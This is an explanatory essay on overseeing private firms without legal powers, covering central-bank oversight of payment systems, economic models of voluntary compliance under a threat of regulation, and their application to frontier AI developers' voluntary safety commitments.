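# Oversight of private firms without statutory powers: published standards, persuasion and the threat of regulation, from payment systems to frontier AI

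## How oversight without legal powers works

In oversight without legal powers, a public body monitors private firms that it has no authority to command. The body publishes standards, judges the firms against them and argues for changes, and the firms know that a law may follow if the argument fails. Central banks have long overseen the companies that move money between banks in this way. Governments now take a similar approach to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts international instruments by legal force, lists those commitments as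 voluntary.

Commitments and standards of this sort are soft law, meaning that they are intended to guide conduct but no court will enforce them as such. *Soft law 2.0*, a worldwide review from Arizona State University, counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI published by the end of 2019. Governments had started about a third of them, so the term covers much more than industry self-regulation. Scholars have never agreed on a definition. *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law* (Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth, 2023) reports a proposal by Fabien Terpan, who places soft law between hard law and no law at all and notes that it can come before, after or alongside a statute. Soft law appeals to public bodies because officials can issue and amend it while a legislature is still debating. The drawback, which Eliantonio and colleagues also stress, is that officials can bypass parliament and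 leave no clear chain of accountability.

Oversight means watching a firm, assessing it against standards and pressing it to change, with or without legal powers. The public body that does this is the overseer. An overseer that lacks legal powers, or prefers not to use them, relies on what central bankers call moral suasion, which means getting a firm to act through argument, standing and pressure instead of legal command. *Open mouth operations* (Jonung, 2023) examines a rare record of moral suasion in private, the confidential minutes of about 160 monthly meetings that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, held with the commercial banks between 1956 and 1973. The minutes record a small, closed group of officials and bank chiefs making policy by threats as well as arguments. The meetings dealt with monetary policy, not the safety of payment systems, and ordinary market tools soon replaced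 them once Sweden deregulated its financial markets in the 1980s.

An overseer also needs a mandate, which establishes who gave it its task, what the task covers and to whom it answers. A mandate can exist without legal powers. For example, a law may make a central bank responsible for the smooth operation of payment systems without allowing it to give anyone orders. A statutory backstop is a set of legal powers held in reserve behind an arrangement that normally runs on cooperation.

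### Neighbouring arrangements

Several other ways of governing an industry resemble oversight without legal powers while firms comply, but differ from it when a firm refuses.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standards | Who judges the firm | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The firm or its trade association | The firm or its trade association | Perhaps complaints from customers and the press |
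| Oversight without legal powers | Public bodies, often several together | The overseer | More pressure, then perhaps a request for a law |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | An industry body with compulsory membership, under a government agency | The industry body, with the agency above it | A penalty from the industry body |
| Statutory regulation | The legislature, or an agency with its authority | The agency | A binding order that a court can enforce |

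A single document can move from one row to another. A developer's safety framework is its own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. The framework is self-regulation while only the developer judges whether it has complied, and comes under oversight once a public body starts to check. A threat of legislation alone does not turn self-regulation into oversight. Video-game publishers set up their rating system to keep the government out of their business, but they were still regulating themselves. *Soft law 2.0* cites the system as an example of soft law with a real incentive behind it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a mixture, in which developers could choose to join private regulators licensed by the government in return for protection from some lawsuits.

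### The central banks' statement of 2005

*Central bank oversight of payment and settlement systems* (2005) gives the clearest official account of oversight without legal powers. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS), in which leading central banks agreed common standards, drew on the practice of fifteen central banks for the report.

Authorities oversee a payment system because its failure harms people who had no say in running it. If one bank cannot pay what it owes at the end of the day, the system may have to unwind many transactions, and banks that were sound that morning may be left short of money. An operator that does not bear these losses will tend to spend too little on preventing them. The overseer is therefore often asking a firm to pay for something that mostly benefits others, which is when persuasion is likely to be hardest.

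One of the report's principles is that central banks should have the powers and capacity to carry out their oversight responsibilities effectively. In its commentary, the committee says that the tools can take any form as long as they work, so the principle does not necessarily call for legislation. It adds that most central banks use moral suasion for day-to-day oversight, and that some find this and their other existing tools are enough. Capacity means qualified staff who can call on the bank's lawyers, auditors and market specialists.

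Seven of the fifteen central banks had, or were about to acquire, direct statutory power to require changes across the systems they oversaw. In Canada, for instance, the central bank's governor could issue a directive to a clearing house whose conduct was likely to leave systemic risk poorly controlled. Three more had such power over only some systems. The central banks of France, Germany, Japan, Sweden and Britain had no such power.

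According to the CPSS, the seven had not yet needed to use their powers to bring about change. Persuasion may have been enough on its own, or the powers may have had an effect without being used, because operators gave way in discussion knowing that an order could follow. The committee's account does not show which explanation is right, and it comes from overseers describing their own success.

The five central banks without statutory powers still had leverage over payment systems. The committee attributes the force of moral suasion to a central bank's position as issuer of the currency and banker to the banks. Payment systems settle through accounts at the central bank, which can attach conditions to the service. In Japan, operators that settled this way had agreed to seek the central bank's approval before making certain changes, including changes to how they managed risk. Developers do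 not need an account at an AI testing institute to do business, and any comparison with central banks has to allow for this difference.

### The cycle, step by step

Suppose a company clears card payments for most of a country and runs everything from a single data centre. The overseer wants it to have a second but cannot order it to build one.

Before it approaches a firm, the overseer publishes standards and the criteria for which firms they apply to. All fifteen central banks had adopted the Core Principles for Systemically Important Payment Systems, a short international list from 2001. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2005) reproduces them, including a requirement that a system's governance be "effective, accountable and transparent". The list also requires the central bank to disclose its main policies, hold its own systems to the principles and oversee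 compliance by the systems it does not operate. These standards are so broad that someone still has to decide what they require of a particular company, such as whether one data centre is enough.

To decide that, the overseer needs to know how the company works, and without legal powers it has to ask. The CPSS report lists possible sources of information, including system rules, business continuity plans, board papers, internal audits and visits to the premises. In practice, central banks relied most on system documentation, reports of activity and direct contact with the operator. Twelve of the fifteen central banks had or would soon have some legal route to information, at least for certain systems. The other three, those of Germany, Japan and Britain, had to rely on contracts and goodwill. Depending on consent is a weakness of this method because the firm can choose what to keep from the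 overseer.

The next step is to assess the company against the standards. The company may assess itself, which keeps the responsibility with the company, where it belongs, or the overseer may form its own view from the evidence. Most central banks combine the two. Some overseers grade the company on each standard, from fully observed to not observed, so that readers can compare its results from year to year.

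The overseer then takes its findings to the company and recommends a change, in this case a second data centre by an agreed date. Whether the recommendation persuades the company depends first on the quality of the analysis behind it. The committee counts this as an advantage of moral suasion, because an overseer that cannot give orders has to make a convincing case. If the company agrees, it remains responsible for the result. Swift, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, is overseen mainly through moral suasion, and it notes that this oversight gives it no certification or approval.

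The overseer later asks for evidence of the work and reassesses the company. The overseer then either closes the matter or decides how much further to push.

### Escalation

The CPSS advises that an overseer facing a refusal can use, or threaten to use, a tool with more impact than its usual one. The tools it describes fall into a rough order, though the CPSS does not prescribe a fixed sequence.

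The overseer first applies pressure in private. It can raise its concerns with the company's board, and if it owns shares in the system or has a seat on the board, it can press them as a shareholder or director. It can also ask other authorities for help. The banks that own or use a payment system usually answer to a banking supervisor, which can make the same case to them.

Publication is the next step up. Some central banks regularly publish their assessments of individual systems and regard this as a strong incentive to improve. Others keep them confidential, or treat publication as a possible sanction that they have never used. A French act of November 2001 put the sequence into law. The Bank of France could recommend that the issuer of an insecure means of payment fix the problem. If the issuer did nothing, the Bank could hear its side and then publish a negative opinion in the official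 gazette. Such an opinion warns shops, banks and customers but does not compel the issuer to act, so publication works only where those users can switch to an alternative. Our imaginary card company clears most of the country's payments, and its customers would have trouble leaving however bad its grade.

A central bank can go further than publishing its concerns and advise others to avoid a system. Under one of the committee's principles, a central bank that lacks confidence in the design or management of a cross-border or multicurrency system should, if necessary, discourage others from using it or providing services to it, for example by identifying these activities as "unsafe and unsound practices". The original 1990 version applied only to institutions under the central bank's own authority, a limit that the 2005 text dropped. The measure is severe, since a payment system that banks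 avoid has no business left. It also relies on legal power, because the committee expected a central bank to act through its oversight powers or together with the regulators of the banks concerned. The overseer would in effect be using authority over the customers to influence a firm that it could not command.

The last step is to ask the legislature for powers. The earlier steps work partly because the overseer could do this, which is why the threat of regulation is so important to the method. The threat, stated or implied, is that a binding law will follow if voluntary conduct falls short. It is credible when the firm believes such a law is likely and burdensome enough to justify changing its behaviour. But only the legislature can carry out the threat, and it may be busy, divided or friendly to the firm.

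In August 2008 the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, publicly asked Congress to consider giving the Federal Reserve explicit authority over the most important payment and settlement systems. He explained in *Reducing Systemic Risk* (Bernanke 2008) that it had no general statutory authority over such systems and relied on moral suasion and a patchwork of powers, drawn largely from its role as a banking supervisor. He did not point to any payment system that had rejected a recommendation. He was speaking during a financial crisis, five months after the Federal Reserve had stepped in to prevent the investment bank Bear Stearns from defaulting, and Congress granted the powers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If legislatures act mainly after disasters, a firm's record of cooperation may have little effect on whether they pass a law, which would weaken the threat of regulation as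 a reason to cooperate.

### What the evidence has to answer

A firm's signature is poor evidence that it complies, and a good grade is only as reliable as the information behind it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines whether AI developers have kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023.

A firm may comply for reasons other than the threat of regulation. The card company might have built its second data centre anyway, because an outage had frightened the board or because large customers insisted. To attribute compliance to the threat, one would want to compare similar firms with and without the prospect of a law, or the same firm before, during and after the threat.

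Oversight without legal powers may work less well for rival AI developers than for payment systems. Payment systems tend towards monopoly because they are expensive to build but each extra payment costs very little to process, so an operator that accepts an expensive safeguard may lose little business. By contrast, a developer that delays a model for further testing may fall behind a competitor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments because when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Rivalry could also weaken the threat of regulation. Each developer might be willing to accept a safeguard if its competitors had to accept it too. Developers would then welcome a law binding them all, and an overseer could not use the threat of that law to persuade them.

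## Formal models: when a firm complies to avoid a law

In the 1990s, when governments were signing hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting industries, many of them in Europe, economists built formal models of how a firm responds to a threat of regulation. The models deal with emissions, but the same algebra applies to a firm choosing a level of safety.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models the basic case. A regulator offers a single firm an agreement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with some probability p. In this model, an agreement acceptable to both sides always exists, and it generally requires more of the firm as p rises. Later models built on Segerson and Miceli's 1998 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

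### The acceptance condition

Let C(s) be what it costs the firm to reach safety level s, and let L be the level that the law would impose. A firm that refuses the overseer's proposal pays C(L) if the law passes and nothing if it fails, so its expected cost is p · C(L). A firm that accepts pays C(s) for certain and, in the model, hears no more about a law. If the firm only wants to keep its expected costs down, it accepts whenever

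C(s) ≤ p · C(L).

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, generalise the condition above to a firm that has already taken some measures unprompted. The two conditions are the same when the firm starts from zero. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that a firm at zero has already taken every precaution that pays for itself, so the scale leaves out anything the firm would have done anyway, such as a second data centre that the board wanted after an outage.

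Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. Suppose that reaching safety level s costs a firm s², and that the law would require level 10 and has a one-in-four chance of passing. The law would cost the firm 100, so refusing to comply voluntarily has an expected cost of 25, and the firm accepts any level up to 5. Going to the legislature would bring level 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average. If the overseer cares only about the average level of safety, both sides gain from any agreement between 2.5 and 5, and where they settle depends on who bargains better.

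The gap between 2.5 and 5 exists because each further step in safety costs the firm more than the last. Going from level 0 to level 1 costs 1, while going from 9 to 10 costs 19. A moderate level for certain is therefore cheaper than a gamble between nothing and a strict law. If every step cost 10, the law would still cost 100, but the firm would accept no more than 2.5, and the overseer would gain nothing from an agreement.

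Measures that a firm must take in full or not at all, such as building a data centre, are even harder to obtain in this way. If the law would require the same data centre the overseer wants, the company does better to wait, because it then pays the full cost only if the law passes. It builds early only if the law would bring further costs, such as fines or an awkward deadline. An overseer may be able to bargain with an AI developer over how long it tests a model, since the developer can do more or less testing. An overseer with a weak threat has much less room to bargain over whether the developer publishes the model's weights, because there is no partial step to agree on.

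### What both sides have to believe about the law

Segerson and Miceli take p, the chance of a law, as given, and the condition works as a basis for bargaining only if the firm and the overseer agree on p. Suppose the overseer still puts the chance at one in four, but the firm, whose lobbyists talk to legislators every week, puts it at one in twenty-five. The firm then accepts nothing above level 2, while the overseer expects 2.5 from the legislature and will not settle for less, so the talks fail even though both sides act sensibly.

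Governments have carried out some threats of regulation and dropped others. When everyone agrees on p, the one-firm model always ends in an agreement and nobody has to ask for a law, so it cannot explain the threats that governments carried out. The explanation has to be something the model leaves out, and a disagreement about p is an obvious candidate.

The condition also assumes that accepting the proposal removes the risk of a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's account, a regulator who signs an agreement commits itself to making no further policy on the matter. An overseer without legal powers can promise not to ask for a law, but it cannot promise that the legislature will not pass one. If the firm in the example sees a one-in-ten chance of a law even after it complies, its limit falls from 5 to about 4.1. If it thinks compliance makes no difference to the chance of a law, its limit is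 zero, because it complies only to reduce that chance.

### A rival that takes fewer precautions

So far the firm has had no competitors. Suppose instead that if it is careful, it loses business worth 16 to a less careful rival. A law would bind the rival too, so the firm loses this business only when it acts alone. It now accepts level s only if s² + 16 is no more than 100p. At a one-in-four chance of a law, the highest level it accepts drops from 5 to 3. At one in ten, refusing has an expected cost of only 10, less than the lost business, so the firm accepts nothing.

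| Chance of a law | Average level if the overseer seeks the law | Most the firm accepts without a rival | Most it accepts if it loses business worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 | Nothing |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

If the firm has no rival, a bargain is possible at any probability of a law below 100%. If it has one, a bargain is possible only when that probability is between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the firm offers less than the overseer can expect from the legislature. Above 80%, the threat is strong enough to overcome the pull of competition and the firm offers a lot, but the overseer does better to seek the law. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them. The figures in the table fit that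 view over most of the range, but not at the top.

Competition also affects the firm's view of legislation. If it moves to level 3 alone, it bears a cost of 25, with 9 for the safeguards and 16 in lost business. If a law held every firm to level 3, it would pay only the 9 for safeguards. It would therefore prefer that law to acting alone, though it might still prefer neither.

A firm that gains from a safer industry may even ask for the law. Suppose an accident at any one company would scare customers away from all of them, and preventing this is worth 12 to the firm. A law at level 3 then leaves it 3 better off, while acting alone leaves it at least 13 worse off. Such a firm can sincerely campaign for legislation and still refuse to act first. The threat of that law would not persuade it to act, but an overseer's threat of a law at level 10, which would cost it 100, still could if the firm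 believed the legislature would pass it.

### Free-riding under a shared threat

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so each firm may hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) begins with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a factory x². The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the factories do not achieve this voluntarily.

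If both factories cut by 2 units, each earns 96. If one makes the whole cut of 4, it earns 84 while the other still earns 100. If neither acts, both pay the tax and end up with 64. A factory therefore does best to refuse if its neighbour has volunteered, since 100 is more than 96, and to make the whole cut if its neighbour has refused, since 84 is more than 64. In equilibrium, one factory makes the whole cut. The industry meets its target but loses 16 in profit, instead of the 8 it would lose if the factories shared the cut.

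The same logic holds for any number of identical firms. Dawson and Segerson prove that there is always a smallest group that gains by meeting the target even if the other firms do nothing. That group is stable because if any member left, every firm would be taxed, including the one that left. A larger group is unstable because a member could leave and the rest would still gain by meeting the target. If their example is extended to five factories and a required cut of 10 units, two factories would cut 5 units each and earn 75 each, while the other three would cut nothing and earn 100 each.

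With five factories, however, it is also stable for nobody to act, because a single volunteer would have to make the whole cut and would lose far more than the tax would cost it. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to settle on the better outcome, since it leaves no firm worse off and some better off. Someone still has to decide which two factories do the cutting. Their paper cites a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms often free-rode on agreements made through trade associations and worried that this could make the agreements collapse.

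The result also assumes that one firm's effort can substitute for another's, which may not be true of safety. When one factory avoids a tonne of pollution, it makes up for a tonne that another emits, so a few volunteers can meet the target for everyone. But testing one company's AI model carefully does nothing to offset the danger of another company's untested model. An overseer of AI developers would therefore want every firm to comply and might have to threaten a law if even one refused. Under that threat, no firm could free-ride, because any refusal would bring about the law. A developer that preferred the law could therefore refuse in order to get it.

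### Acting first to forestall a law

Firms can act before an overseer proposes anything. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), the threat comes from consumers, who must spend time and money organising before they can lobby for a stricter law. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether a political campaign is still worth the effort.

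When organising is very expensive, consumers would not organise anyway, so the firms do nothing. At a moderate cost, the firms do just enough to keep consumers out of politics, and they have to do more as organising gets cheaper. If it becomes cheap enough, satisfying consumers in advance may cost the firms more than fighting them in the legislature, and voluntary action can stop altogether. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should pay for consumer campaigns. Free-riding makes it harder to forestall a law here too, because firms that cannot coordinate will do less than they would have agreed on together. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors cooperate on voluntary cuts, which competition authorities might otherwise regard with suspicion.

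Maxwell and colleagues find that, under fairly general conditions, consumers gain even when a firm takes a modest voluntary step to avoid a stronger law, because they could still have lobbied for the law and chose not to. Fleckinger and Glachant are more pessimistic. Their model adds a regulator who must work to get a law passed, for instance by gathering evidence that the pollution needs regulating and that the rules would not ruin the firm. The more the firm has already done, the less the regulator gains from this work, so the regulator makes less effort and a law becomes less likely.

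The earlier example shows how a firm can gain by acting early. Suppose the firm moves to level 2 before talks start, and the overseer, partly satisfied, lets the chance of a law fall from 25% to 15%. The firm has spent 4 on early safeguards, but the threat it faces in the talks is weaker, so the highest level it will then accept falls from 5 to about 4.3. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, such early action makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates an agreement, and better off if the regulator can only seek a law. The harm disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law would be but not whether it passes.

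The two models differ mainly in who is waiting to respond to the firm. If the firm acts early, a public that is slow to organise may get something it would otherwise have gone without, while an overseer that was already preparing to negotiate may get less than it would have done. An overseer of AI developers could be in either position, depending on whether it has the staff and political backing to make a case for legislation.

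Experiments suggest that forestalling can work on real people. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. But early action can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, show that if the law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from a firm that has revealed how cheaply it can comply, which would give an AI developer with an unusually good safety team a reason not to publicise it.

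### Promises that nobody can enforce

All of this assumes that a firm that agrees to a level of safety will deliver it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because almost no voluntary agreement with polluters is legally binding. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and the resulting law comes later. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if this costs less than the law would, after discounting the law's cost for the delay.

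In Glachant's model, the firm will sign any agreement, because even one it later breaks postpones the law. Its signature is therefore no evidence that it intends to comply, and it will comply only if doing so costs little. A regulator that does not know how heavily the firm discounts the future can only estimate the chance that it will comply. That chance falls as the agreement becomes more demanding, so the regulator may do best to ask for less than it wants.

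Suppose a law would take two years to arrive in the running example, and the firm discounts future costs at 25% a year. An expected cost of 25 in two years is then equivalent to a cost of 16 today. The firm will sign a promise at level 5 or level 10, but it will keep one only up to level 4. If the overseer would also notice a breach only half the time, that limit falls to about 2.8. If the careless rival is put back into the example and takes business worth 16, the limit falls to zero even if the overseer notices every breach.

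These last two steps may matter more for AI than for pollution or payments. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions directly, but an overseer of AI developers depends largely on what they choose to disclose. A company may also give little weight to a law two or three years away if it expects the next year's products to decide its market position.

In Glachant's model, the firm's lobbying of legislators has two opposite effects. It weakens the law, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But the weakened law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so lobbying makes it easier to cheat. The published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant 2007), concludes that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. AI developers may lobby that effectively, but they are less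 likely to give the future enough weight when they are racing to release the next model.

### The enforcement pyramid

Most of these models give the overseer a single threat. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator does better with a graded series of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. Most of the work takes place at the wide base, where the regulator uses persuasion. If that fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence.

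The idea builds on the political scientist John Scholz's account of regulation as a repeated game. If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm is tempted to evade the rules and the regulator is tempted to punish it whatever it does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet many times, the regulator can start by cooperating, penalize evasion, and forgive the firm once it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that having severe sanctions in reserve allows the regulator to start gently.

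They also warned against relying on one drastic sanction. A regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely do so, and the company knows it. An overseer without legal powers has a similar problem, because it has few options between persuading a firm and asking for a law. The central banks fill some of this gap with intermediate steps, such as publishing a critical assessment.

A law also works poorly as a penalty in a repeated game. The regulator's strategy depends on punishing the firm that cheated and rewarding the one that did not, but a statute binds both. If one AI developer breaks a commitment and the legislature responds with a law for the whole industry, the developers that kept their commitments are penalized too. Unlike a fine, the law also stays in place after the offender resumes complying.

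### Safety pledges in a race between AI developers

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model AI development as a race between two teams to complete about 100 steps. At each step, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost it 1, or skips them and moves one and a half times as fast. The teams also split a market worth 4 at each step, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. Because the prize is so large, speed matters far more than the cost of precautions. But a team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

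Whether skipping precautions makes sense depends on the risk of disaster. Two careless teams finish sooner than two careful ones, and with these numbers they do better on average as long as the risk is below one in three. Above about 78%, teams choose to be careful without any encouragement. Between those figures, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but a careless team facing a careful one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes, so carelessness spreads.

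Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree to it. If a team signs and then skips precautions, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A team that refuses to sign can take any risks without penalty. The simulation follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most, and records how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

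The pledge improves outcomes mainly in the middle range of risk, where the most successful teams sign, take precautions if the other team has also signed, and punish those that break the pledge. If the other team refuses to sign, they skip precautions too, so a team can't exploit a careful opponent by refusing. Some AI companies' safety frameworks similarly reserve the right to relax a safeguard if a rival goes without it. At low risk, most teams refuse the pledge and race ahead, which in the model is the best result for them. Punishing all carelessness, whether or not a team had signed, would have slowed them down for no benefit, and this is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

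The pledge's effect depends heavily on the penalty for cheating. In the main runs, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful team. A penalty half as large slows the cheat only to a careful team's speed, and the pledge then does less good in the middle range. When the team that imposes the penalty loses as much speed as the cheat does, players who sign and cheat can survive. With no penalty, signing and cheating would be advantageous over most of that range, because the cheat would face a careful opponent and keep its full speed.

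In this model, signing a pledge is voluntary, but breaking it brings a penalty. Han and colleagues suggest that the parties could use legal contracts to enforce the pledges, which would then no longer be soft law. The commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 carry no comparable penalty. The simulation also assumes that someone detects every breach and that players copy one another over many races. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they may see themselves as running a single race.

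The case for leaving risk-takers alone rests on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless team. An AI disaster, like the failure of a payment system, might well hurt outsiders too. In the model, carelessness is the better choice for society until the risk of disaster reaches one in three. If a disaster also did outsiders damage equal in value to the prize, that threshold would fall to one in six. With damage worth nine times the prize, it would fall to one in thirty. In that case, teams facing a risk between one in thirty and one in three would still do best for themselves by refusing the pledge, and the scheme would let them do so without penalty.

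## Central-bank records: British payment systems and Swift

In the formal models, a firm complies when it expects refusal to bring a law that would leave it worse off than complying. Central banks have published enough about their dealings with payment companies to compare two long cases with that prediction. The Bank of England oversaw Britain's payment systems without legal powers until the end of 2009. A group of central banks led by the National Bank of Belgium has overseen Swift, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, since 1998. In both cases, legislators eventually passed a statute.

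### The Bank of England's mandate

*The role of central banks in payment systems oversight* (2005), by Andrew Haldane and Edwin Latter of the Bank of England, explains how the British arrangement worked. By their figures, British payment systems handled about £130 trillion in 2003, or 120 times the country's annual output. The Bank focused most on the systems that moved the largest sums between financial institutions. It also oversaw systems that moved far less money, because millions of people relied on them to receive wages and pay bills.

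| System | What it carried | Transactions a day, 2004 | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAPS Sterling | Large or urgent payments, including house purchases | 112,000 | £206 billion |
| CREST | Payments for shares, government bonds and money-market securities | 253,000 | £269 billion |
| BACS | Wages, benefits and Direct Debits | 18.1 million | £11 billion |
| Cheque and Credit Clearings | Cheques and paper credits | 8.2 million | £5 billion |
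| LINK | Withdrawals from other banks' cash machines | 6.1 million | £0.2 billion |

The Bank's responsibility for these systems rested on a 1997 memorandum that divided work between the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and markets. The companies that ran the payment systems were not parties to it, and no statute set out the Bank's duties or gave it powers over those companies. Haldane and Latter call this somewhat unusual, since many other central banks had responsibilities set out in law.

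The Bank was also about to lose a source of influence. In 1998 the FSA took over its job of supervising Britain's commercial banks, which owned and used the payment systems.

The Bank oversaw one of its own operations. Its Banking Services area ran the accounts across which CHAPS and CREST settled, so the Bank kept the staff who ran those accounts separate from the staff who assessed them. This reduced the conflict of interest, but both groups still worked for the same institution.

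### Ten principles and four grades

The Bank of England judged the systems against the Core Principles, an international list from 2001. The Bank's *Oversight of Payment Systems* (2009) reproduces all ten, which are paraphrased below in plainer words.

| Principle | What the system should have or do |
|---|---|
| I | A sound legal basis in every country concerned |
| II | Rules that let participants understand the financial risks they take on |
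| III | Clear procedures for managing those risks, with responsibilities assigned and incentives to contain them |
| IV | Final settlement on the same day, at the latest by the day's end |
| V | If it settles net balances, the ability to finish even when the participant that owes most cannot pay |
| VI | Settlement in central-bank money, or in something almost as safe |
| VII | Security, reliability and a backup that can complete the day's work |
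| VIII | A service that is practical for users and efficient for the economy |
| IX | Objective, published entry criteria that allow fair and open access |
| X | Effective, accountable and transparent governance |

The Bank graded each main system on each principle as observed, broadly observed, partly observed or not observed. It published the grades in annual reports covering 2004 to 2008. According to Haldane and Latter, the reports were meant to make the Bank's own work more transparent and accountable to the Treasury, the FSA, the operators and the public.

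The grades need careful reading because the Bank did not want full compliance from every system. It expected more of systems whose failure could do more damage, and it sometimes asked the most important ones to go beyond the principles. The Bank could therefore accept a small system's failure to meet a principle, yet ask a large system that met it to do more.

The Bank officials who awarded the grades were also responsible for getting the systems to improve, so better grades reflected well on them. Changes that left evidence outside the Bank, such as a signed agreement or a new member, are easier to trust. But oversight did not necessarily cause even those changes. The Bank oversaw all the major systems at once, so there is no similar British system without an overseer to compare them with.

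### What the Bank wanted the systems to change

Haldane and Latter give three examples of the changes the Bank was seeking in 2005. The first concerned BACS and the Cheque and Credit Clearings, which added up what the banks owed one another and settled only the balances. This greatly reduces the cash banks need but creates a risk if one bank cannot pay.

Suppose that in one day bank A's customers pay £100 million to bank B's, bank B's customers pay £90 million to bank C's, and bank C's customers pay £70 million to bank A's. After netting, A owes £30 million, B is due £10 million and C is due £20 million. A transfer of £30 million therefore settles £260 million of payments. If A fails that afternoon, the system might cancel every payment to and from A and recalculate. B would lose the £100 million it expected from A but would still owe C £90 million. Although B was sound, it would have to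 find £90 million by the evening instead of receiving £10 million.

The Bank wanted the members to sign a Liquidity Funding and Collateralisation Agreement. Under such an agreement, the surviving members supply the missing £30 million against collateral, and settlement goes ahead, as Principle V requires. The members also had their own good reasons to sign, because any of them could have been bank B.

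The second change would have been harder to get if the banks had considered only their own costs. Many banks were not direct members of CHAPS or CREST and sent their payments through a bank that was, a practice known as tiering. CHAPS settled each payment between members individually and immediately across accounts at the Bank of England, so these payments did not leave members in debt to one another. But a bank outside the system and the member it used could still owe each other large sums during the day. The Bank of England encouraged more banks to join, but joining cost money, and existing members may have valued the business they did for banks outside, so neither side had an obvious reason to hurry.

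For the third change, the Bank of England could provide the remedy itself. LCH.Clearnet stood between buyers and sellers in several financial markets and collected cash from its members as security. A commercial bank holding this cash might fail, so the Bank was working to take over that role for sterling and euro payments. It therefore had to persuade others only to use a safer bank account, not to adopt a costly new safeguard.

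Haldane and Latter also questioned how the operators were governed. They doubted that joint ownership by users, as in many systems, protected the wider public, which had no vote but would suffer if a system failed. They suggested that operators appoint independent or public-interest directors.

Over the following years the Bank obtained the liquidity agreement, wider membership and changes in governance. Haldane and Latter had acknowledged in their article that the Bank "cannot enact this remedial action" because it had no statutory powers over the systems or their participants. They did not say what the Bank would do if an operator refused, so an operator reading the article would have had to guess.

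### Other sources of leverage

The Bank had some influence without legislation because it was the settlement agent for the most important systems, whose operators needed its cooperation every day. But it could hardly have threatened to close their accounts, since that would have stopped the payments it was trying to protect. Its position was more useful for attaching conditions to a service, or for offering a new one, as it did with LCH.Clearnet.

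The Bank could also offer legal protection. Under 1999 regulations, it could "designate" a payment system, which stopped an insolvent participant's creditors from challenging payments the system had already settled. The Bank designated CHAPS in 2000 and CLS, an international system for settling foreign-exchange trades, in 2002. Designation was valuable to an operator, but Haldane and Latter did not count it as a power of oversight, because a system could run without it and the Bank could not make anyone apply.

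The Bank could only persuade CREST and LCH.Clearnet, but the FSA was responsible for making sure that they met the legal requirements for recognition, and could enforce them. The Bank coordinated with the FSA when it assessed the payment arrangements inside the two systems. BACS and the cheque clearings are therefore better evidence of what persuasion can do alone, although the FSA supervised the banks that owned them.

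The government also warned the industry that it would legislate, but on competition instead of safety. A government review led by Don Cruickshank had found that the banks' control over payments might discourage new entrants. Finextra's *Bank of England warns on payment system risks* reports that the Bank responded by telling the government that uncontrolled competition in payments could endanger the financial system. The Bank's paper on the subject dates from 2000.

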